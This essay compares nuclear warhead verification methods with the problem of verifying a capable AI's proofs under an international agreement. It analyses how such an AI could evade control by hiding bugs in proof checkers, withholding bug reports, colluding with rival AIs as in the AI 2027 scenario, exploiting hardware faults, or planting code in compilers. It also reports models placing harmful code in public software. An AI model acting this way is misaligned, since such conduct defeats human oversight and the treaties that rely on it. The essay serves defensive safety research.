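From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, worked on a way to put plutonium from weapons under permanent international monitoring. Shea recalls in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they considered verifying that each object was a warhead or warhead part of a particular model. They decided that this would raise far greater security concerns, and settled for confirming that a container held a significant amount of weapons-grade plutonium. A country could have passed this test with plutonium that had never been in a warhead, but that plutonium would still have come under monitoring.

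AVNG, the instrument that grew out of this work, ran three tests. According to *Testing the AVNG*, a green light for each meant that plutonium was present, that its mass was more than 2 kg, and that it contained less than a tenth as much plutonium-240 as plutonium-239. The barrier hid the exact figures. Smith writes in *AVNG* that all three parties took part in the initial design, the United States paid for the final system, and the Russian weapons laboratory VNIIEF built it.

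VNIIEF demonstrated the device to American observers in June 2009. The device was in a secure area, and the observers sat in a conference room with a telephone link to it. Each afternoon they watched a video of the morning's measurements. To check that the video was genuine, they telephoned requests such as "smile and wave at the camera", and each day they handed over an object that nobody could have predicted, such as an airline baggage tag, which then had to appear in the video (Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, *AVNG Authentication Features*).

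The device had an open mode, which displayed the full measurement of plutonium samples that were not secret, and a secure mode, which showed only the lights. A cheating host might have built it to measure correctly in open mode and give false results in secure mode. To prevent this, the design used a measuring computer and a control computer. Only the control computer received the signal that set the mode. Data could pass to it from the measuring computer but not back, so the measurement could not depend on the mode.

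This safeguard works only if the device follows the design, which the observers could not confirm from a conference room. They chose which sample VNIIEF measured next, and once asked for a calibration with an empty container, and the results on the video matched their choices. That is good evidence that the device could measure plutonium, but little evidence against a hidden switch that nobody used that week. Thron and colleagues accept that such checks generally can't give absolute confidence. Ordinary tests of a proof checker have the same weakness, because they would not expose one that misbehaves only when it reads a secret pattern.

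Americans had earlier shown a similar device to Russian visitors. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, they invited the visitors to examine the equipment up close, but only after shutting it down.

In 2002 the initiative's working group reported finding no technical problem that would prevent the IAEA from doing the job. This looks too optimistic. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014) describes a seminar at which Shea, who had headed the IAEA's office for the initiative, said it was still unresolved how one party could check an instrument without making the others trust it less. The initiative ended because new governments in Washington and Moscow lost interest. Neither country went on to negotiate an agreement to use its methods, so nobody found out whether inspectors would have relied on the green light.

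### One design, built in two countries

Britain and Norway tried designing the device together. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain from helping it acquire any, so they had to work without exchanging weapons secrets. They agreed on one design for an information barrier, and each country built a copy.

Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes a rehearsal in Norway in June 2009 in which the countries swapped roles. Norway played "Torland", which was dismantling a bomb called Odin, and Britain played the inspectors from "Luvania". Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The inspectors used the information barrier four times during the dismantling, and each time it confirmed the notional plutonium.

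The electronics were modular. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module, then take the removed one away and check it. After the measurement, they could still have examined every module except the one that processed the data, which is where a hidden switch would be most useful.

During the rehearsal, nobody checked the host's equipment for tampering. The host also supplied the seals for doors and containers, but the inspectors protected these by gluing glitter to each seal and photographing the random pattern. They later compared photographs on their own computers, so the host could not have replaced a seal unnoticed. Some of the seals peeled off the painted walls.

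Norway and the United Kingdom also acknowledge that none of their measures could confirm that the object was an Odin bomb. The green light showed only that the container held the declared type of radioactive material, and inspectors had to rely on the host's documents for the rest. They call this the initialisation problem. A theorem about a model of the guard program has a similar limitation, because the real guard may behave differently from the model.

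By 2015 the device could recognise weapons-grade plutonium in the laboratory. *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) reports that the team wrote two versions of its software to see which would be easier to check. One was in Ada, which needs a compiler, and the other was in assembly language, in which each line corresponds closely to one machine instruction. Ada is easier to read, but Thompson's compiler gives a clear reason to use assembly language, which people can compare with the executable line by line. The two governments stress that the device is a research tool and would be challenging to use in real inspections.

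### Choosing devices at random

*Random Selection as a Confidence Building Tool*, by MacArthur, Hauck and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, proposes a way to settle who examines the device last. The host would present several identical copies, after examining all of them in private if it wished. The inspectors would then pick one at random to measure the warhead and others to take home and dismantle. They would never need to open the device that measured the warhead, and the host couldn't tamper with that device alone, because nobody would know in advance which one it would be.

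Suppose the host presents ten devices, two of them altered, and the inspectors take three apart. The chance that all three are good is

8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8 = 47%

so the inspectors have a 53% chance of catching the host, if they always recognise an altered device when they open it. The same method gives the other figures in the table. The last column assumes that the host alters whichever number of devices gives it the best chance of getting an altered one into use without the inspectors finding any.

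| Devices taken apart | Host caught if 1 of 10 is altered | Host caught if 2 are altered | Host caught if 5 are altered | Host's best chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 28% |
| 2 | 20% | 38% | 78% | 18% |
| 3 | 30% | 53% | 92% | 13% |
| 5 | 50% | 78% | 99.6% | 10% |
| 9 | 90% | 100% | 100% | 10% |

Taking apart more devices soon stops a host from altering many of them, but it can't reduce the host's best chance below 10%, because a single altered device may be the one in use, as with the batch of 20 chips. Only a larger batch makes that less likely.

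Taking apart more than five devices is still worthwhile, because the inspectors are then more likely to discover a failed attempt to cheat. A host that sees the inspectors pick a good device can present a real warhead. The inspectors will probably never learn that the host tried to cheat if they take apart only one other device, but they will always find out if they take apart all nine.

The calculation assumes that nobody changes or swaps a device after the selection. MacArthur and colleagues warn this may be hard to ensure when the chosen device is a large machine in the host's building, deep inside the host's country. The inspectors also have to watch the copies they take home throughout the journey. In their 2012 paper, MacArthur and colleagues add jointly sealed spares and a joint test just before the measurement, but say the practical side of random selection is not well understood.

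### A processor from the 1970s

By 2019 the inspection instruments had become harder to check. One American system used five computers, and another ran Windows XP. Moritz Kütt and Glaser had built an instrument in 2015 that ran Linux on a board with a proprietary processor. *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concludes that thirty years of research had not produced a device both sides would accept, and blames a lack of trust in the electronics. Russian and American weapons scientists had already discussed a "trusted processor" in a 2007 talk by Kryukov, Talantov and colleagues.

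Kütt and Glaser built their next device around the 6502, a processor from the 1970s that powered early home computers and arcade games. It has 4,237 transistors, whereas a modern processor has billions. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit, and built a working replica from separate transistors. Kütt and Glaser doubt that any other processor's circuit is better understood.

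They give two reasons to trust it: such a weak processor leaves little room for hidden software, and the program is only about 4,000 bytes long, so inspectors can read it. The first reason helps the host more than the inspectors, because recording and transmitting secrets takes some computing, whereas a switch that always turns the light green could take only a few instructions. The inspectors have to find those instructions by reading the program.

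Their better reason is the chip's age. Anyone planting a useful flaw in a 6502 forty years ago would have had to foresee an inspection device that nobody had designed yet. Thompson had a similar difficulty, because his compiler had to recognise source code that nobody had written yet, but he at least knew which programs to expect.

### How the prototype works

The prototype is an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s, with two added circuit cards. One supplies high voltage to a standard gamma-ray detector. The other turns each pulse from the detector into a number from 0 to 255 that represents the gamma ray's energy. The program calibrates this scale using gamma rays of a known energy from thorium-containing welding rods wrapped around the detector.

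The device compares the object with a template, a stored measurement of an item known to be genuine. In an inspection, the reference item could be a warhead that inspectors had picked at random from a missile. The program counts 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands, and computes

χ² = sum over the 12 bands of (M − T)² / T

where M is the number of gamma rays measured in a band and T is the number in the template. If a band has 400 in the template and 420 in the measurement, it adds 1 to the total, about what chance variation would add. If the measurement has 500, the band adds 25. The device rejects the object if the total exceeds a limit that the two sides have agreed on. Kütt and Glaser set theirs at 100 for the test.

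The test used a cobalt source as the genuine item and the same source with a little radioactive caesium added as the fake. In 150 measurements of each, the totals were clearly distinct. A measurement would take two to three minutes at the counting rate expected in an inspection. The recorded energies were essentially as good as those from a modern system. The test shows that a 6502 is powerful enough for this work, but it did not involve a real warhead or anyone trying to cheat.

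### Old chips, new copies and other parts

Inspectors are unlikely to run out of 6502 processors, since the current manufacturer estimates that up to ten billion may exist. But the manufacturer still makes them, so a 6502 isn't necessarily old. A host could also have a factory make a copy with extra circuits and print an old date on it. A modern manufacturing process could fit the original circuit and many millions of other transistors into the space of the original chip. If an old processor failed during an inspection programme, its replacement would raise the same doubts.

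Kütt and Glaser suggest using an X-ray microscope to compare chips with the known design, or finding direct proof of the chips' age, but they leave both for later work. The comparison should be far easier than for a modern chip, because the 6502's features are about 8 microns wide, hundreds of times larger than those on the chips that Puschner and colleagues examined. Proof of age depends mainly on who has held the chip, so one from 1982 that has spent decades in the host's own warehouse is less convincing than one the inspectors bought at random from a collector.

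Both sides also need to check every part between the detector and the light, not just the processor. A corrupted converter on the second card could ignore the detector and send the numbers that a genuine warhead would produce, and the 6502, working correctly, would report a match. Researchers are still working on how to detect such tampering. LBNL's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Arms Control Monitoring and Safeguards Projects* lists a January 2026 paper on using fuzz testing to find tampered gamma-ray detectors.

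*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) argues that nobody can yet fully inspect modern digital chips, and uses an analogue information barrier instead of a digital one. In tests, its device cleared genuine items of highly enriched uranium and rejected a fake made of depleted uranium. An analogue barrier is a promising way to check a radiation measurement, but a proof checker needs a digital computer.

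### When one side is far better at inspecting

The nuclear methods assume that inspectors can recognise an altered device if they have enough time with it. MacArthur and colleagues say that random selection depends on this ability, and that complete reverse engineering is possible in the inspectors' own laboratory. The assumption was reasonable for the United States and Russia, which both had weapons laboratories and were about equally able to examine a circuit. People might not be able to recognise an alteration made by a more capable AI. If they had only a 1% chance of recognising it, the AI could put the same alteration in all ten devices and succeed about 99% of the time, compared with 10% for the nuclear host in the table.

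Joint design has the same weakness. MacArthur and colleagues rely on each side's right to veto a design, but a veto is useful only to a party that can see what is wrong. They also expect a host to refrain from cheating because it will be the inspector on the return visit. An AI that could detect any trick people tried would have less to fear from that visit. They explicitly leave aside the case in which one party isn't committed to the agreement, which is the case people would worry about most with an AI.

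Norway and the United Kingdom distinguish trust, a belief about the other side's motives, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Two states can distrust each other and still be confident that they would detect cheating. People facing a more capable AI can't get that confidence by copying the nuclear procedures, but they could change the roles by building the devices themselves and letting the AI inspect them, since it is the better inspector. To keep it from tampering, they could let it choose some copies at random to inspect and never take those copies back.

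The age and simplicity of a 6502 would also help against an AI, but the chip is far too small to check a proof of several gigabytes. People would need a larger machine with the same advantages.

People checking a proof might also have less to hide than a nuclear host. After an inspector takes a measurement, the host may never let anyone open the device again. If neither side needs to keep the AI's proof secret, people can check it on as many machines as they like, publish the results, and take the machines apart afterwards.

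## Whether people could build and audit a verifier without AI

People who fear that an AI has hidden something in a checker could refuse its help. *Provably safe systems* (2023), a proposal for controlling very capable AI with proofs, makes this sound easy. The AI finds the proof, and people need to understand only the specification and a checker of "just a few hundred lines of human-written code". But people would still have to write that checker, audit it, run it on hardware the AI has not influenced, and keep doing all this as the proofs grow.

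### Writing a checker

People have written many small checkers. Chris Bailey's Nanoda has under 5,000 lines, and HOL Light's kernel has about 500. Some of the simplest are for Metamath, a language for mathematical proofs whose checkers verify little besides substitution. Carneiro calls writing a Metamath checker "a weekend project" in *Mathematics in the Computer* (2021).

A short proof in *Carnap Ten Years Later* (Leach-Krouse, 2026) shows why. It uses two patterns and one rule to prove that every statement implies itself. The arrow means "implies".

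- H1: p → (q → p)
- H2: (p → (q → r)) → ((p → q) → (p → r))
- MP: from p and p → q, conclude q

The proof has five lines:

1. a → ((a → a) → a), by H1
2. a → (a → a), by H1
3. (a → ((a → a) → a)) → ((a → (a → a)) → (a → a)), by H2
4. (a → (a → a)) → (a → a), by MP from lines 1 and 3
5. a → a, by MP from lines 2 and 4

The checker checks line 1 by putting "a" for p and "a → a" for q in H1 and comparing the result with the line. It checks line 4 by confirming that line 3 consists of line 1, an arrow and line 4. A program that does this and applies a few more rules, mostly about variables, can check Metamath's main library, which has over 40,000 proofs according to Metamath's website. Wheeler lists five programs that routinely check the library, written in five programming languages by more than five people.

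Metamath checkers are small partly because they leave some of the checking to people. A Metamath definition is just a new axiom, and *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that only one of 17 checkers tests whether definitions are harmless. An AI could therefore make its promise about the guard true by adding a definition.

Carneiro's Metamath Zero prevents this by using two files. People write the first, which contains the axioms and the statement to prove. The AI supplies the second, which contains the proof and may add definitions and intermediate theorems but no axioms. *Metamath Zero* describes a hypothetical open competition to prove Fermat's Last Theorem, in which the checker must withstand dishonest entries several gigabytes long. People would need something very close to this for an agreement with an AI. Carneiro's checker for this format is about 2,000 lines of C. Leach-Krouse has since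 presented another, and describes the checker the format needs as small enough to fit in one person's head.

Proving a program correct takes much longer than writing it. Anthropic estimates that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. A small checker should take less work, and line counts can make such proofs look harder than they are. *Papers with computer-checked proofs* (Bernstein, 2025) reports that machine-checked proofs for four papers took a few weeks per paper, although one needed 9,951 lines. Bernstein proved one paper's theorems twice, in 15 days with Lean and in 12 with HOL Light, which has a simpler logic but required more background work. This is one person's experience, but it suggests that a simple logic need not slow people down. Even if a checker did take 20 person-years, governments could easily fund that for an agreement this important.

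### Hours of reading

Kemerer and Paulk (2009), in *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality*, studied two sets of programs, 371 and 246 in number, and recommend reading no more than 200 lines an hour. A teaching slide, University of Washington's *Inspection rate*, gives a much slower pace for inspection by a team, in which 500 statements can take 40 person-hours including preparation. If we count each statement as a line, the two rates give these totals:

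| Program | Lines | One reader, at 200 lines an hour | Team inspection, at 40 person-hours per 500 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| HOL Light's kernel | 500 | 2.5 hours | 40 person-hours |
| Metamath Zero checker | 2,000 | 10 hours | 160 person-hours |
| Nanoda | 5,000 | 25 hours | 400 person-hours |
| Philipp's AI-written checkers | 132,000 | 660 hours | 10,600 person-hours |

People could feasibly read even the code in the last row. One reader would need about four months of full-time work, and a team would need about five person-years. These figures are probably too low, because much of that code consists of formal proofs, which are harder to read than ordinary programs. The AI agents could also rewrite all of it a month later, and the readers would have to start again.

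What readers miss is a bigger problem than the time they need. At the recommended pace, Kemerer and Paulk found that reviewers caught "more than half" of the defects in code. Suppose that a checker has ten errors and each reader finds half of them. If readers missed errors independently, five readers would leave an average of

10 × (1/2)<sup>5</sup> = 0.3

errors, after 125 hours of reading for a checker the size of Nanoda. But some errors are hard for everyone to see, so five readers will usually leave more than this. Kemerer and Paulk's programmers were also looking for their own honest mistakes, not for flaws that somebody had designed to escape notice.

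A proof that the checker is correct helps, but as with Candle, people can't rely on the checker itself to check that proof. Carneiro hopes to prove the Metamath Zero checker correct in its own system, but accepts that people will still have to verify some of it themselves.

### Running it on an old processor

*Metamath Zero* reports that its checker got through Metamath's main library, then 34 MB, in 195 milliseconds on one core of a 3.9 GHz processor. We can estimate how long a simple 32-bit processor from about 1990, running at 25 MHz, would take:

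1. At 3.9 billion cycles a second, 0.195 seconds is about 760 million cycles.
2. A modern processor may complete as many as four instructions per cycle, so this is at most about 3 billion instructions.
3. The old processor handles half as many bits at a time, and each of its instructions takes several cycles. If it needs 10 cycles to do the work of one modern instruction, the total is 30 billion cycles.
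4. At 25 million cycles a second, that takes 1,200 seconds, or 20 minutes.

The library has grown by about a third since then, so checking it would now take nearly half an hour. If the AI's proof about the guard fills 5 GB, it is about 150 times the size of the old library and would take about two days to check. The figure of 10 cycles is a guess, but even if it is ten times too low, the check would take only three weeks. A 6502 like the one in the nuclear prototype would probably need more than a year.

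The estimate assumes that the proof is in a form easy to check. The Metamath library took only 195 milliseconds to check because another program had first rearranged it and added information. The AI could do this work for its own proof. Nobody has to trust the result, because the checker will reject the proof if the AI rearranges it badly.

Memory is less of a problem than it would be for Lean. The checker needed less than 1 MB of working memory, because it reads the proof in a single pass and discards the details of each theorem after checking it. However, it rereads the statements of earlier theorems from the file, and an untrusted drive could have changed them. People could avoid this risk by copying the statements, which are much shorter than the proofs, into the old machine's memory.

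### Keeping up as proofs grow

A longer proof doesn't require a longer checker. Leach-Krouse says a correct Metamath Zero checker never needs to change, because people can add a new logic as data instead of code.

Checking time normally grows in proportion to the length of the proof. But if a proof repeatedly uses a theorem with an enormous statement, the checker rereads the statement each time, and checking time can grow with the square of the proof's length. *Metamath Zero* dismisses such proofs as contrived, but a hostile AI could construct one deliberately. That would only delay the verdict, and people could reject any proof that exceeded a time limit.

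The AI might prefer to write its proofs in Lean. It could then translate them into Metamath Zero's format, as Carneiro has suggested doing with Lean proofs. The translation can't make the checker accept a false theorem, but it could change what the theorem is about, so people should write the statement directly in Metamath Zero. Lean's developers added features to their kernel to make it faster or more convenient, and people would have to resist doing the same to this checker.

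The specifications are harder to keep up with, because each new guard needs a new description of what it should do, and somebody has to read it. Philipp names four practices that contributed most to the project, including independent review and a second checker for each format. Philipp says none of them depends on AI, but AI made it practical to apply them to every component. People working without AI would have to be more selective, for example by allowing the more capable AI to offer proofs only about a few simple guards.

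They would also need to keep enough experts who can read proofs and programs. If AI systems write nearly all of both, few people will have a professional reason to learn to read them. The parties to an agreement meant to last for decades would have to pay to train these experts, much as governments maintain weapons laboratories partly to preserve skills.

### What careful readers have missed

Experience in 2026 counts against relying on people alone. AI models found soundness errors in Lean's and Rocq's kernels within months, although experts had worked on both for years. Those kernels are larger and more complicated than a Metamath checker, so the comparison is not entirely fair. But the small checkers' clean record is weak evidence that they are sound, because nobody has reported a comparable AI search of them.

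It would also be hard to keep AI out, because AI now writes much of the software that people would use to build a checker, such as editors, compilers and operating systems. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both reported that models under test placed harmful code in public software channels in 2026. Someone who downloads an ordinary compiler today can't assume that only humans wrote it or that every contributor meant well.

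Reading the formal statement may be the hardest part. In the best case, the statement is short. Carneiro's complete Metamath Zero file for Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, fits on four slides, including the axioms of logic and arithmetic. *Metamath Zero* predicts that even extreme cases would need only a few thousand lines, which one person could read in a couple of days.

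But people often misread much shorter statements. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 theorems from a leading journal into formal statements and reviewed the translations. AI models then found mistakes in 11 of them. For another seven, the models found that the published paper had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The same source reports that Formal Conjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had needed 511 corrections by October 2026, about one for every seven statements.

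Specifications of programs are no more reliable. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (2026) audited the 161 reference specifications in a test of AI-written Lean code and flagged 80 as having bugs. In 21 cases, the specification reflected a complete misinterpretation of the task. Some of the flagged bugs may not be real, but the number is high for specifications that were supposed to be the standard of correctness.

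*Formal Conjectures* (2026) sorts the mistakes in its own collection by type. Some come from missing brackets, and others from features of Lean such as its treatment of subtraction. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting a larger number from a smaller one gives 0. Suppose a specification of the guard says that approvals minus launches must equal 0. A guard that let five copies start on three approvals would satisfy it, because 3 − 5 = 0 in Lean, even though the specification appears to require the two numbers to be equal.

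Proving a theorem does not reliably expose this kind of mistake. In *AuXSpec* (2026), people reviewed 300 programming problems with formal specifications, 14 of which were wrong. Only the review found the error in nine of these specifications. Each of the nine already had a proof that a test program agreed with it, but the test program contained the same error. The review also missed two errors that people found only when they attempted a proof. People should therefore both review a specification and attempt proofs, including proofs of simple consequences that they know the right specification must have. For the guard, one such consequence is that with three approvals it never allows a fourth launch. The specification with the faulty subtraction would fail that test.

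### Using AI only to attack the checker

As a middle course between trusting the AI's code and refusing its help, people can write the checker and the specification themselves and use AI systems only to look for errors in them. The mathematicians who translated the *Annals* theorems did this, examining each problem the models flagged and fixing the real ones themselves.

This works because people can confirm an error no matter who reports it. If the AI claims that the checker accepts a false proof, it can supply the proof for people to run through the checker. If the checker accepts a proof of 0 = 1, for example, they know it is faulty. An error in a specification is nearly as easy to confirm, because the AI can describe a guard that meets the specification but still lets an unapproved copy through. People should write the repair themselves, since a repair from the AI could introduce a new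 flaw.

If the AI reports nothing, however, people can't tell whether it found nothing or kept what it found. An AI that has to submit proofs to this checker has a reason to keep a bug secret. Suppose people think there is an even chance that the checker has a bug that would let a false proof through, and that the AI would find such a bug 90% of the time. After the AI has searched and reported nothing, the chance that there is a bug is

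(1 − 0.9r) / (2 − 0.9r)

where r is the chance that the AI reports a bug it has found.

| If the AI finds a bug, it reports it | Chance of a bug after it reports nothing |
|---|---|
| always | 9% |
| half the time | 35% |
| never | 50% |

If the AI never reports what it finds, people learn nothing about the checker from the search. The chance that a bug exists is still 50%, and people are worse off than before because there is now a 45% chance that the AI knows how to exploit one. If the AI is honest, any remaining bug is one it failed to find and so couldn't yet exploit.

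The AI's earlier bug reports don't solve this problem, because an AI could report nine bugs to earn people's confidence and hide a tenth. People could plant errors in copies of the checker to see whether the AI reports them, as a reviewer did to test one of Philipp's programs. That would measure how good the AI is at finding errors, but a capable AI might recognise the planted ones and report only those.

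Letting AI systems search the checker for bugs still makes sense, because a determined AI will do so anyway if it can get a copy. Every bug these systems report helps people, and the search does harm only if people stop looking themselves because the systems reported nothing.

### Rivals, older models and archived tools

People could ask several competing AI systems to search the checker for bugs. A bug would then stay secret only if every system that found it chose not to report it. Suppose the checker has a 50% chance of containing a bug, and each system independently finds a bug 90% of the time and reports half of what it finds. If one system reports nothing, the chance of a bug falls to 35%. If three systems report nothing, it falls to 14%. A large reward for the first report would encourage the systems to report what they find.

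The weakness is that the systems may not be independent. Rivals from different companies would be better than models from one family, for the reason Philipp gave about reviewers. But if all of them have to prove their promises to the same checker, each could exploit the same bug, and all would have a reason not to report it. The best rival for this purpose has no proofs of its own to submit and loses if the others cheat.

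Another option is to use an older model, which people have had longer to study and which is less likely to be able to deceive them or to coordinate with a newer system. But an older model is also worse at finding bugs. Breitner suspects that the models that found the errors in Lean's kernel had only just become strong enough to do so. If so, a model from a year earlier might have searched the same kernel and honestly reported that it found nothing, and that report would be little evidence about what a stronger AI could find.

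Using tools written before AI wrote code avoids the question of whether an AI was honest when it helped to make them, and Metamath has changed so little that its old checkers are still useful. *mmverify* (Levien, 2002) is a short checker written in Python, and somebody posted a copy online in March 2019. With programs like this and an old compiler or a bootstrap seed like Guix's, which is 357 bytes, people could have a complete set of tools that no AI helped to make.

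The age of these checkers is hard to establish. The 2019 copy has a copyright date of 2002, but it contains a note from June 2005, and its first line specifies Python 3, which did not exist in 2002. People have evidently changed the program since Levien wrote it. The project page of a later copy, Levien's *mmverify.py*, lists 91 rounds of changes. The changes may all be harmless, but anyone who wants a checker from before AI has to find a dated copy of that exact version. They would also need an equally old copy of Python, which is a far larger program than the checker.

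Old checkers can also contain mistakes that an AI could exploit. The AI can't alter a disc in a vault, but it can study a published copy of the same program at length and look for an invalid proof that the program accepts. It couldn't study a new checker that people wrote in secret, but nobody outside the project could look for honest errors in that checker either. Since Metamath checkers are quick to write, people could use both kinds and accept the AI's proof only if every checker accepts it.

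## What a treaty resting on proofs would still take on trust

Several writers have proposed controlling a very capable AI by making it prove things to a checker. Most of them say much more about what the AI should prove than about how people would know the checker was sound.

### What the proposals say about the checker

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about controlling superintelligent AI, considered an AI that could only answer questions. In most versions, the AI could still influence people through its answers. An AI sealed in a chamber on the Moon, with only a radio link, could manipulate whoever read them. Even if it could send only a few bits, it could pick the answer that led people towards building a hostile AI. In the version that might be safe, people choose a theorem in advance, and the AI may output only a proof of it in standard set theory. A checker reads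 the proof and outputs 0 or 1, and then people destroy the checker with thermite. But such an AI seems nearly useless, because the hard part of AI safety is working out which theorems one needs.

That drawback matters less for an agreement, since people already know what they want proved, namely that the guard never lets an unapproved copy through. But the design assumes the checker is correct, and destroying the checker prevents anyone from examining it later. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI* describes a similar arrangement where the checker passes on one bit and discards the proof. The paper extends the idea to any question whose "yes" comes with evidence that is quick to check, and to interactive proofs, in which the checker and the AI exchange messages.

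*Provably safe systems*, by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, is stricter, allowing an AI to write a program and the proof that the program is safe, "but not the proof-checker". Tegmark and Omohundro want drones, DNA synthesisers and AI chips to block any program or action that lacks an accepted proof. They acknowledge that security then depends on the hardware that checks the proofs, and they list reliable tamper detection among the unsolved problems.

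In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) divide the task into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model. Their "verifier" includes the software that finds the proof as well as the checker. They rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and reserve the top level for proofs short enough for people to read. For formal proofs, they think level 9 is enough because people need to understand only the checker.

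They also suggest that such proofs could help parties cooperate when they hardly trust each other, and point out that verification helped several nuclear treaties win ratification. The comparison is a little generous, because nuclear rivals still have no warhead-measuring instrument that both accept. This is mainly because they distrust the electronics, which a proof checker also needs.

*AI 2027*, a fictional scenario published in April 2025, describes how an agreement could fail when AIs design the means of enforcing it. In one of its two endings, the United States and China agree in 2029 to stop an arms race. Their superintelligent AIs propose replacing themselves with a single successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to help both countries flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, and each country relies on its own AI to catch the other's cheating. International monitors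 watch as America installs it. But the two AIs have made a deal at humanity's expense, and Consensus-1 serves their goals.

In the other ending, people notice that their AI is deceiving them and slow down, but AIs still write most of the safety case and the tests for the first superintelligence. A scenario can't show how likely any of this is, but this one describes a problem with the agreed system itself, which monitors would miss however carefully they checked that the agreed system was installed.

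Newer treaty proposals mostly rely on people monitoring other people and their computers. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose that a coalition led by the United States and China limit the scale of AI training and enforce this by tracking AI chips. They warn that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends a plan in which the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each country would regulate its own companies while the others verified what they did. About 99% of the computing power that matters is in data centres large enough to declare, and the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion. Neither plan needs a proof checker,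 but a ten-year delay would give people time to build and examine one before they had to rely on it.

### Seven things people would have to trust

If people avoid the mistake in *AI 2027* and build the checker themselves, they would still have to trust at least seven things. The table lists what an AI could do about each by choosing the proofs, writing some of the checker's code, or influencing compilers and chips.

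| What people take on trust | By choosing the proofs, the AI could | By writing code, it could | By influencing compilers and chips, it could |
|---|---|---|---|
| The logic is consistent | use a contradiction that people haven't found | build in a logic that contains one | do nothing |
| People understand the checker's specification | exploit a case they overlooked | leave such a case open | change the text on their screens |
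| The machine works as described | set off a hidden flaw | make the program set it off | create the flaw |
| Nobody alters the machine after inspection | do nothing | change the program in an update | corrupt a replacement part |
| The checkers' builders worked independently | exploit a mistake they all made | supply code to several of them | corrupt a tool they all used |
| The cryptography is secure | forge a signature | choose a weak method | make secret numbers predictable |
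| Inspectors know what to look for | use a trick they have never heard of | hide a flaw they wouldn't recognise | make a change they wouldn't recognise |

Because of Gödel's theorem, people have to assume that some logic is consistent. Kang and Kim still consider this better than trusting a separate safety claim for every new program, since all the proofs in one logic share a single assumption, which mathematicians have studied for a century.

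People can weaken the assumption by choosing a weaker logic, and a proof about the guard may not need a strong one. Kang and Kim explain that such proofs usually rely on an invariant, a property that is true at the start and stays true after every step of the program. For example, if the guard counts approvals and launches, the invariant could be that launches never exceed approvals.

1. Both counts start at 0, so the invariant holds.
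2. The guard allows a launch only when launches are fewer than approvals, and it never reduces the number of approvals. So no step can break the invariant.
3. As long as the invariant holds, there have been no more launches than approvals.

The proof covers every possible run of the program, however long, and uses only elementary arithmetic. If somebody found a contradiction in set theory, the proof would still hold unless the contradiction also affected arithmetic. A real guard would need a far longer proof, but not necessarily a stronger logic.

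The checker's specification is easier to get right than the guard's, because it can stay the same for decades while many people study it. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest asking AI systems for cases in which two candidate specifications differ. Suppose one version lets a step cite a later step and the other doesn't. An AI could show people a certificate in which steps 5 and 6 cite each other, and they would see at once that the first version allows circular reasoning. As with bug reports, though, the AI may withhold a more useful example, and no procedure can confirm that people have understood every consequence of the specification they wrote.

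*Provably safe systems* calls for proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack. The device might have sensors for temperature, pressure, acceleration and radiation, and erase its secret keys if they detected tampering. Such a proof would be about a physical model of the device, so it would be only as good as the model. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have already broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware. In many memory chips, for example, rapidly reading one row of cells can change bits in the next row. An AI that controlled only the proof might be able to exploit this by writing a certificate that made the checker read its memory in the right pattern. Running the checker on several unrelated machines would help, since the same pattern would be unlikely to cause the same error in all of them. People would still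 be relying on physics and on factories, which they can't check by proof alone.

Custody of the machines depends on guards, seals, cameras and records. People can make it easier by keeping the machines in several countries and by replacing a broken machine with one they have inspected, never repairing it. They also have to protect the verdicts. *Provably safe systems* suggests that an operating system could remember which proofs it has checked, to avoid checking them again. An AI that could add one line to that list would not need to fool the checker. Seals and cameras provide only evidence that nobody tampered with the list or the machine, and people have to judge how good that evidence is.

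Independence is hard to establish because it concerns everything that the builders read, used and discussed. Two teams in rival countries that have never met may still have used the same AI to look for bugs. In *AI 2027* the two AIs have different goals, but both gain more by cooperating against people than by exposing each other. *How to Avoid Debate*, a 2026 paper, raises a related problem for "debate", a method in which two AIs argue and a person judges. The method assumes that the AIs are equally able and that one of them is truthful, which may not be realistic. The paper instead studies interactive proofs with a single AI, which could let a weak checker work without help from an honest second AI. People would still have to build that checker. They could make independence more likely by separating the teams, forbidding AI tools and using programs that existed before the AI did, but they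 couldn't prove that everyone had followed the rules.

People rely on cryptography whenever they use a short code to stand for something longer. For example, ten sites could confirm that they are checking the same statement by comparing its "fingerprint", a number calculated from the file. If the AI knew how to make two files with the same fingerprint, it could send a harmless statement to the checkers and put a different one in the agreement. People can avoid this by comparing whole files, which is slow but requires no assumption about what the AI can calculate. The sum-check protocol, which lets a slow chip check a fast one, likewise works against a cheat with unlimited computing power. But *Provably safe systems* relies on cryptographic signatures in many places, and a treaty covering thousands of devices probably couldn't do without them. People would then have to assume that the AI hasn't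 found an attack they have missed.

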